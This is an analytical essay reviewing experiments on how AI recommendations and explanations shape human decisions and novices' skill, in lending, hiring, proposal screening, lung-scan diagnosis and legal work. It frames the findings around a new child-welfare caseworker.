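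An explanation can also be more output from the same model. In their lending pilot, Jakubik and colleagues showed some participants the model's predicted profit or loss, in dollars, for each choice. These participants relied on the recommendations more than those who saw factor weights or no explanation, particularly when the recommendations were wrong. The likely reason is that a dollar figure makes the recommendation seem more concrete but gives a lay person nothing to compare with the application. Jakubik and colleagues describe the finding as preliminary.

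People may also choose not to see an explanation. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to help decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to overrule its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when Chan hid the borrowers' demographics or presented the explanations as purely financial. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance, in which participants preferred not to know something that might have made them feel obliged to give up money.

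In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have made them more accurate. Chan attributes this to a failure to reason contingently, that is, to work out in advance what they would do with each possible explanation.

A hypothetical example shows how such an explanation can help. The caseworker has learned by phone that a child's father has moved out, and the family's score is high. Suppose half of the high scores in such families are based mainly on the father's past, and only 20 percent of those families need an investigation. In the other half, 70 percent do. Overall, 45 percent of the families need an investigation, so without an explanation she does best by closing every file and is right 55 percent of the time. With an explanation, she can close the files where the score is based mainly on the father's past and investigate the others, which makes her right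 75 percent of the time.

The explanation gains her 20 points only because she combines it with information the model doesn't have. To realise that the explanation is worth having before she sees it, she has to imagine both versions. This may be especially hard for a novice who has never overruled a score for a good reason.

In its summary of these findings, the D^3 Institute at Harvard advises organisations to give staff incentives to use explanations. That seems sensible for an explanation like the one in this example, but less so for one that mostly persuades.

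### Sound reasoning with something missing

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied written arguments, which might seem the easiest kind of explanation to check because anyone can read them. The 752 participants, recruited online, acted as hiring managers. They learned from ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, learned from the same ten cases and made a recommendation for each candidate.

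For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model both had ratings for education and experience. For the last 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the others in the formula used to calculate the right answers. The researchers told them that the model did not have this rating. For each candidate, participants gave their own answer, saw the model's recommendation, and answered again.

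One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw one brief line of reasoning that led to it, and a third saw three such lines.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the model, participant knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

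Participants who saw the model's reasoning agreed with the model more often, even when they knew it lacked the most important rating. Their accuracy also improved less once they had that rating. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning led people to rely less on their own knowledge. The length of the reasoning hardly mattered.

The effect is real but modest, since people who saw the extensive reasoning still got more than four-fifths of the gain. Part of the shortfall may be harmless, because seeing the reasoning made participants slightly more accurate with the first 20 candidates, when relying on the model was a good idea, leaving them less room to improve. The difference in agreement on the later candidates is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how people did earlier.

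This kind of error is hard to catch by reading carefully. The model's argument about education and experience could be flawless and still lead to the wrong answer, because it left out the deciding fact. A participant who checked the argument for mistakes might well feel reassured when she found none. To use what she knew, she had to ask what was missing. The caseworker who has spoken to the teacher faces the same problem when a language model writes her a sensible summary of the family's history.

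### Reasons for turning down an idea

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a real competition. MIT Solve, which supports businesses with a social purpose, had to screen proposals for improving access to health care. In the experiment, 72 people connected with the organisation and 156 outside volunteers decided whether 48 proposals should go through to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

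Screeners with GPT-4 were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than screeners without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion, screeners complied 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons. Seeing reasons made no difference when the criterion was objective, meaning a matter of fact. The reasons therefore had more influence when they were harder to check. They affected the experts and the volunteers alike.

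Lane and colleagues also tracked screeners' mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a factual criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule the recommendation, especially if they saw reasons for it. Looking closely at the reasons may have made them more critical, or they may have clicked more to confirm doubts they already had.

Accounts of the experiment agree that the extra compliance did not lead to better decisions, but they disagree about whether the reasons made decisions worse. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that screeners with GPT-4 outperformed those without it whether or not they saw reasons, and that the reasons added no further benefit. But *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an article in the trade publication iStart, quotes the researchers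 as writing that recommendations improve decisions when given without reasons but not when given with them, which would mean that the reasons cancelled out the benefit of the advice.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account by the technology company Okoone, adds that the researchers judged the quality of screeners' decisions by their agreement with four experts. Screeners who saw reasons for rejecting a proposal turned down more ideas that these experts would have advanced. People shown GPT-4's advice agreed with it about 75 percent of the time, with or without reasons, compared with 54 percent for those who didn't see it. The harm therefore came from which recommendations people followed rather than how many. The experts could themselves be wrong about which ideas will succeed, particularly unconventional ones at an early stage.

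A caseworker who follows a persuasive argument for closing a file could make a more serious mistake than a screener who turns down a good proposal. Both seldom find out what they missed, because a closed file or a rejected proposal usually produces no further evidence, so written reasons could mislead a novice for a long time before anyone noticed.

### Asking for an answer first

An organisation can change what people do before they see an explanation, rather than improve the explanation itself. Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which includes asking people for their own answer first or making them wait for the AI's, in an experiment summarised by Vasconcelos and colleagues. It led people to follow fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones. Participants performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

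Forcing people to think before they see the recommendation seems to have made them more sceptical in general, but not much better at telling good advice from bad. The added scepticism is useful if the machine is often wrong, but a nuisance if it is nearly always right. People's dislike of being forced also matters, because busy staff can easily type in a quick guess to get to the recommendation.

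Participants in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment judged every candidate themselves first, but they still agreed more with the model when they saw its reasoning. Judging first may still have helped somewhat, but the experiment had no group that skipped this step, so its effect is unknown. Teams in Douglas County also discussed each report before seeing the score, and they mostly defended their first decision afterward. Asking novices to decide first ensures that they have a view of their own, but they may still abandon a good view or keep a bad one.

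One clear advantage is that it shows a supervisor what the novice thought before she had any help, which a polished note written afterwards can't do.

### A less accurate recommendation that helped more

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, changed the recommendation itself. About 1,080 people recruited online decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, some good and some bad. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Every participant could see a chart of how role and type together determined who was good.

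All the engineers were good, so participants needed no help with them. They were much less sure about sales, where 60 percent of applicants were good, and communications, where 40 percent were. A perfectly rational person using only the role or only the personality type would get 76 percent of the decisions right.

The ordinary algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of all applicants of that type were good. The researchers' version applied the same rule but counted only applicants who weren't engineers. The two differed only on type E. Three of the five type-E applicants were good, so the ordinary algorithm recommended hiring them. Fewer than half of the type-E applicants who weren't engineers were good, so the researchers' version recommended against hiring type E. This was bad advice for type-E engineers, but participants already knew to hire every engineer.

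McLaughlin and Spiess also tested both versions with no recommendation for types B and C, which left participants to decide about those applicants themselves.

| Recommendations | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 76.2% |
| Ordinary algorithm, silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Tuned to sales and communications | 81.6% |
| Tuned to sales and communications, silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

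People did best with the tuned version that covered every applicant, though its lead over the tuned version with gaps could be due to chance. On its own, it would have been right about only 72 percent of the applicants, compared with 76 percent for the ordinary algorithm. People still did better with it because it made its mistakes on applicants whose answers they already knew.

The opposite happened with the written reasoning in the other hiring experiment, where people made too little use of what they knew. One difference is that the rule for engineers was certain and simple, whereas participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment had to weigh personality fit against two other ratings. Another is that McLaughlin and Spiess showed participants exactly how the algorithm turned each type into a recommendation. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations got at least one question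 about their algorithm wrong. Among those 376, the differences between the designs were mostly too noisy to be statistically significant.

A real agency would have to find out where its staff need help. McLaughlin and Spiess derive a cautious rule that uses records of decisions people made without any recommendation. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the algorithm should recommend hiring a type of applicant when at least half of the past rejections of that type were wrong, and recommend rejecting it when at least half of the past hires were wrong. Otherwise it should usually make no recommendation.

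The rule is safe partly because it doesn't assume that people know when to ignore advice, but for the same reason it can miss the best design. When participants without recommendations rejected type-E applicants, they were wrong 53 percent of the time, so the rule would recommend hiring type E, the opposite of what worked best. To find the better design, an agency would have to try several versions on randomly chosen cases and compare the results.

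It would also have to do this separately for new staff. The tuned version works only if people reliably overrule it in the cases they are supposed to know. The participants had a chart showing that every engineer was good, but a caseworker in her first month has no such chart. If she doesn't yet know which cases are easy and copies every recommendation, she gets the tuned version's 72 percent instead of the 76 percent she would have gotten from the ordinary version.

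## What can novices do once the recommendation is taken away?

A novice who copies every recommendation can get good results for months and still know no more than she did in her first week. If her supervisor then gives her new files with the tool switched off, she has to work out the answers herself.

Unaided performance is the strongest test of whether a prediction has changed a novice's reasoning and not just her output, but it doesn't show exactly what has changed. A caseworker may do well because she now understands which family histories are worrying, or because she has memorised that four earlier reports usually meant a high score.

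### Which groups to compare

The basic experiment has a practice phase, in which some people get help and others don't, and then a test phase without help. Researchers can also give some people help in the test phase, which makes four groups. Different pairs of groups answer different questions:

- If both groups take the test alone but only one practised with the machine, the difference shows how the machine affected learning.
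- If neither group practised with the machine but only one has it in the test, the difference is the immediate effect of help. It can be large even if nobody has learned anything.
- If both groups have the machine in the test but only one practised with it, the difference shows whether practice makes people better at using it.

A drop in accuracy after the recommendation is taken away does not by itself show that novices have lost a skill. For example, their accuracy might fall from 80 to 65 percent. If they would have scored 65 percent without ever seeing a recommendation, the fall only reflects how good the recommendations were.

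Both groups also need the same amount of practice. If novices who see a score finish 40 files in the time the others take to finish 20, researchers have to choose between giving both groups the same number of files and giving them the same amount of time.

### Predictions that stop without warning

In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022), 291 people in Britain played 12 online investment games of five rounds each. In every round, players chose between a risky asset, which was better if the market was high, and a safe one, which was better if the market was low. Four fictional experts each gave an opinion on the market. Each expert's reliability depended on whether the economy was good or bad, and players learned which it was only at the end of each game.

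In a good economy, the market was high 70 percent of the time and Expert 1 was right 80 percent of the time. If Expert 1 said "high", the chance of a high market rose to about 90 percent (odds of 7 to 3 multiplied by 4 to 1). In a bad economy, Expert 1 was right only half the time, so the same opinion left the chance of a high market at 30 percent. Players weren't told any of this and had to work it out by trial and error, with feedback after every round.

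A random half of the players also saw a prediction from a statistical model that was right about 85 percent of the time. After six games, the predictions stopped without warning. The table shows how often players chose the better asset.

| | First six games | Last six games |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions in the first six games | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| No predictions | 60.2% | 65.1% |

Players did almost ten points worse after losing the predictions, mostly because they no longer had a good answer on the screen. The effect on their learning is the 3.2-point gap between them and the players who had practised alone.

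Players without predictions chose correctly 55.6 percent of the time in their first game and 66.1 percent in their seventh. Players who had just lost the predictions scored 61.3 percent in that seventh game. By this rough comparison, practising with the predictions taught players about half as much as practising without them.

The gap also shrank quickly. It was five or six points in the first two games after the predictions stopped, but small enough in the last four to be due to chance. Bauer and colleagues' overall test treats each player's 30 decisions as independent, which probably makes the average gap look more certain than it is.

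Over all 12 games, the players who started with predictions made more correct choices than the other players, 66.8 percent against 62.7. They were 11.5 percentage points ahead while they had the predictions and 3.2 points behind afterwards. Even if the later gap had never closed, they would have stayed ahead overall until they had played more than three times as long without predictions as with them. A manager might reasonably accept the later loss for the earlier gain, unless the predictions are most likely to fail when mistakes do the most harm. Bauer and colleagues point out that prediction models become unreliable when circumstances change, which is when an organisation most needs people who can decide without them.

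### An unlucky first prediction

Bauer and colleagues suspected that blind trust caused the gap. Over the first six games, players overruled the predictions less and less often, even when the predictions were wrong, so they were not learning when to doubt them.

To test this, the researchers compared players whose first prediction was wrong with the other players who received predictions. The markets were drawn at random, and 12.1 percent of players with predictions got a wrong one in the first round. Later predictions were just as good for these players as for the others, but they overruled 25.9 percent of the predictions, compared with 20.4 percent for the others. After the predictions stopped, they chose correctly 65.4 percent of the time, about the same as players who had practised alone. The others who had lost the predictions chose correctly 61.4 percent of the time.

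This comparison is clever because luck decided who saw the early mistake. But only 18 of the 149 players (12.1 percent) saw it, and the difference in their later performance is not significant at the 5 percent level. If the difference is real, distrusting the predictions did little harm, since these players did only three points worse while they had them, and that gap could also be due to chance.

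Bauer and colleagues recommend making clear to staff that the machine is imperfect. But all of their players already knew how accurate it was, and most still relied on it more over time. People may learn something from seeing the machine fail that they don't learn from an accuracy figure. That is another reason to show a new caseworker old files in which the score was misleading, ideally before she has seen it succeed.

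### Lung scans with help in training, in the task, or in both

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two newer experiments with the opposite result. The researchers taught 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. The trainees were about 23 years old on average and new to reading scans.

The first experiment used all four groups, with 84 trainees in each. Everyone attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. In one version of the workshop, an AI system outlined the suspicious spot, estimated the chance of cancer and listed seven measurements, such as the spot's volume. In the other version, the same instructor covered the same cases without the AI. The trainees then classified 30 new scans as benign or malignant, with or without the AI. The AI was right on 25 of the 30, based on the results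 of surgery or three years of follow-up.

| | No AI in the task | AI in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Trained with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Trainees who had seen the AI only in the workshop did 3.2 percentage points better alone than those who had never seen it, or about one more correct scan in 30. Given the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice that. Coincidentally, Bauer and colleagues found a loss of the same size.

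He and colleagues write that training with the AI helped more when the AI was also present in the task. The gain was then 5.8 points, 2.6 points more than when the AI was absent. That difference could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.7 points by a rough calculation from the published figures.

They also conclude that training helped people judge when to follow the AI and when to overrule it. In the accounting formula, training raised r, accuracy when the AI was right, from 77 to 85 percent, which means the trained group rejected less good advice. But s, accuracy when the AI was wrong, stayed at about 66 percent, so the group was no better at catching bad advice.

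The researchers' evidence that trained people were better at overruling the AI comes from a second analysis, which counts the AI as calling a scan malignant only if it gave at least a 95 percent chance of cancer. If the AI gives a 90 percent chance and the patient does have cancer, this analysis counts the AI as wrong, and it counts a trainee who agrees with the AI and diagnoses cancer as having overruled it. Judging by the number of observations, this raises the number of AI errors from five to 13. Trained people did better on those 13 scans, but for many of the scans this probably meant following the AI.

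Trainees who had the AI only during the task missed more cancers than those who never had it, which average accuracy does not show. They found just 71 percent of the cancers, compared with about 79 percent, though they also raised fewer false alarms. Perhaps a low estimate from the AI reassured them too easily. Trainees who had the AI in both phases found about 83 percent, which is not clearly different from the result without it.

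### Learning from the tool while using it

The second experiment by He and colleagues, with 240 other trainees, is closer to learning on the job. One group had the AI for the first 15 scans and then lost it. They got 87.7 percent of the last 15 right, compared with 77.8 percent for trainees who had worked alone throughout. A third group also worked alone on all the scans, but in the workshop they had seen a reduced version of the AI that showed only the outline and the estimated chance of cancer. They scored 82.4 percent.

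The gain of 9.9 points is about one and a half scans out of 15, and three times the gain from the workshop in the first experiment. The comparison is fair in the basic sense that the other group diagnosed the same number of scans beforehand. But the trainees took the test immediately after practising, so nobody knows whether they would have done as well a month later. The main results also combine easy and hard scans, so they don't show whether the trainees had learned to diagnose the hard ones.

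He and colleagues suggest that people learned from the AI because it showed them a prediction together with the evidence for it. A trainee can look at the outlined spot, see that the AI gives it an 80 percent chance of being malignant, and begin to connect the two, though she still has to look at the scan herself. The third group's result supports this explanation, since those trainees improved without seeing the measurements.

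### Do they make the same mistakes?

An agency may ask two new caseworkers for separate opinions on a difficult file. The second opinion adds little if both caseworkers make the same mistakes, which could easily happen if they learned from the same algorithm.

For each wrong answer, He and colleagues counted how many other trainees in the same group had got the same scan wrong. They also calculated how accurate groups of three trainees would have been if they had decided by majority vote. The table gives the results of the first experiment.

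| | Others who made the same error, on average | One trainee's accuracy | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1 | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| AI in training only | 41.3 | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| AI in the task only | 25.7 | 75.5% | 82.6% |
| AI in both | 21.2 | 81.3% | 88.8% |

Shared errors fell in every group that had the AI, but they fell least in the group that had it only during training. He et al. conclude that training with the AI leads people to read scans in the same way, while using it during the task helps each person develop their own way.

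However, the count of shared errors falls automatically when people make fewer errors. If 84 people each get 32 percent of scans wrong and their errors are spread evenly, about 27 of the other 83 will be wrong on any given scan. The actual figure without AI was 47, about 1.8 times as many, because some scans were misread by nearly everyone. The same ratio was about 1.7 with AI in training only, 1.3 with AI in the task only and 1.4 with both. So AI in the task spread the errors more evenly across scans, while AI in training mainly reduced their number.

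This may have a simpler explanation than individual ways of reading scans. Most people who worked alone misread the hard scans. If the AI got many of those scans right, it would have removed these shared errors and left each person's occasional slips.

The evidence that this diversity lasts is weaker. In the second experiment, trainees who had lost the AI shared each error with 18.4 others on average, compared with 31.9 for those who had always worked alone. After the same rough adjustment, both figures are between 1.8 and 1.9 times what evenly spread errors would produce. The trainees who had practised with the AI made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes seem to have been just as concentrated on the same scans.

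### A rule to remember

A machine can also give people a general rule to apply themselves. *Improving human sequential decision making with reinforcement learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports experiments in which people playing a game received a single machine-generated tip. Over several rounds, they came to follow the tip and build on it. According to He and colleagues, people's later decisions improved, and not only because they followed the advice.

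Researchers can't take a tip away, because people remember it, but they can test for learning by looking at decisions the tip doesn't cover. If those improve too, the players may have worked something out for themselves, or following the tip may have put them in a stronger position that made the next decisions easier. Researchers have to separate these two effects.

A tip for the caseworker might be to find out, whenever a caller describes an injury, who was looking after the child that day. She could ignore or misapply the tip, but she would have to read the file to use it. It would also be useful when the agency's system is down.

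### Patent lawyers after three months

All of these tests took place within hours, and none involved a language model. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed patent lawyers who used an AI drafting tool in their daily work for three months. Two of the researchers describe the main result in words in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, but the figures come from press accounts and other summaries.

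Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* describes a study of an AI tool for drafting patents, involving 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. Independent attorneys scored the drafts without knowing which lawyers had the tool. Drafts by lawyers with the tool were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90. The lawyers also said they saved time. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* reports a saving of about 10 minutes out of 112 in the first round, but the saving in the second round could have been due to chance.

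*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, describes an experiment with 133 patent lawyers. After 90 days, all of them reviewed and corrected a patent application without AI. The summary reports that senior lawyers who had used the AI tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on this review than seniors who hadn't. Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, had gained more than seniors when drafting with the tool, but their gain on the unaided review was small enough to be due to chance. Juniors who had used the tool wrote more strong reviews and more weak ones than juniors who hadn't.

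Autor tells young professionals to beware of "the illusion of competence", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. That may be good advice, but the trial gives it little support. Only 24 junior lawyers did the unaided review, 17 who had used the tool and 7 who had not. Comparing groups this small leaves a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors did, or lost as much. A few unusual scores could also explain why the juniors' results were more spread out.

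The small number is partly a result of the design. The registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 participants, with twice as many lawyers using the tool as not. One stated reason for the imbalance was that Google wanted to acquire users. Google paid for the experiment, supplied the tool and is a client of the firms. Of the 133 lawyers, 42 did not complete everything. If those who disliked the tool or struggled with it were more likely to leave, the remaining groups are no longer quite comparable.

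The trial shows that a better draft written with the tool's help is weak evidence of a better lawyer, but it doesn't show that the tool made junior lawyers worse. Some of them had practised for years, so they weren't novices in the way a caseworker in her first month is. They were also tested on reviewing a draft, which is a different job from writing one, so their writing might have improved without affecting their results.

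### Law students who kept their notes

Law students in another experiment did better after the AI was gone. *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, an article by the researchers in National Law Review, describes a randomised trial with upper-level students at the University of Minnesota. The students summarised a set of legal sources, applied them to a client's problem, and then revised their memo. Some could use AI for the summary, but none could use it to apply the sources. La Gaceta reports that 91 students took part and names Nicholas Bednar as the lead author.

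The students who had used AI did better on the client's problem than the students who had worked alone, though the researchers had expected them to do worse. The AI had improved their summaries by 50 to 70 percent, and the client's problem built on those summaries. This is good news for a law firm, but it doesn't show that the students had become better at legal reasoning. A student with a clear and complete summary starts the next task with an advantage, even if she wrote little of it. To test the students' reasoning, the researchers would have had to give everyone a new problem with new sources.

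In the final stage, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos got better and strong ones often got worse, which the researchers take as a sign that AI can dilute careful reasoning. But unusually high and low scores tend to move towards the average when work is scored again. Since nobody revised without AI, the trial can't show whether AI made the strong memos worse.

### Complete answers and hints

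Several experiments with language models did find a loss of skill or understanding. In a study summarised by He and colleagues, high-school students who practised mathematics with a version of GPT that gave complete solutions did worse once they no longer had it. The harm was smaller with a version that withheld the answers. Software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors in code, especially if they had let the AI write or debug the code.

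Liu and colleagues ran experiments in 2026 in which 1,222 participants had help from an AI with reasoning and comprehension tasks. When they later worked without it, they performed worse and gave up sooner. Their lower scores may partly reflect reduced persistence rather than lost skill. A researcher could check by paying more for correct answers in the test phase, which should restore effort much more than knowledge.

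Liu and colleagues found the loss mainly among people who had asked the AI for direct solutions. That fits the difference between the two versions of the mathematics tutor, but it is weaker evidence because the participants chose how to use the AI. Someone who finds reasoning puzzles hard or boring is more likely to ask for the solution, and would probably have done worse later anyway. Any comparison of heavy and light users has the same problem. In the tutor study, the researchers avoided it by deciding what help the students got.

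Getting complete text from an AI doesn't always prevent learning. In *Coach not crutch*, a 2025 paper on writing practice, people who practised cover letters with AI improved their writing more than people who practised without it, even though they put in less effort. A finished cover letter is also an example whose structure the reader can borrow next time, while the answer to an equation contains much less to reuse.

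### Who had feedback, and who had to try first?

People could see the help from the start in all of these experiments. The differences between the experiments therefore can't come from requiring people to answer before they see the machine's answer, though that is an obvious way to protect learning.

| | Feedback during practice | Had to answer before seeing help | Later performance without help |
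|---|---|---|---|
| Investment game, predictions for six games | After every decision | No | 3.2 points worse, soon fading |
| Lung scans, AI in the workshop | Instructor explained the cases | No | 3.2 points better |
| Lung scans, AI for the first 15 scans | None described | No | 9.9 points better |
| Patent lawyers, AI for three months | Whatever came with their normal work | No | Seniors better, juniors unclear |

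Earlier studies cited by He and colleagues suggest that help can hinder learning if it comes before people have tried to understand the task. The trainees in their own study saw the prediction from the first scan and still learned, so trying the task without help first isn't always necessary, though it might have helped them learn more.

Feedback is a more likely explanation. In the investment game, everyone learned after each round what the market had done, so players without predictions had all the information they needed to work out the pattern. The predictions mostly gave the other players a reason not to try. The trainees who read scans alone seem to have had no feedback, so they could practise on 15 scans without finding out which ones they had got wrong. For the trainees who were given predictions, a prediction that was right five times out of six was a fairly good substitute for a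 teacher's correction.

The form of the prediction could explain the results equally well. The AI outlined the spot it was judging, so trainees could see what a likely cancer looks like. The model in the investment game gave only its conclusion, without indicating which expert to believe. Strong incentives for accuracy, which He et al. also credit, are a less convincing explanation. The top 3 percent of trainees won about $29 each, an average of less than a dollar per participant, while the investment players earned a bonus for every good decision.

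An experiment could separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the prediction's form. Researchers would give trainees scans with no prediction, a percentage alone, or a percentage and an outline. Within each group, only some trainees would see the correct diagnosis afterwards. Everyone would then read new scans without help. If predictions help mainly by replacing feedback, then among trainees who saw the correct diagnosis, those given predictions should gain less over those given none, or even do worse. If the outline teaches them, those who saw it should stay ahead.

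Caseworkers also get little feedback on the files they close, so a risk score could teach a new caseworker something that practice alone would not. But the score in Colorado comes without an outline of the evidence and draws only on the family's past. At most, it could teach her which histories tend to end badly, and she would have to learn from someone else how to judge the phone call.
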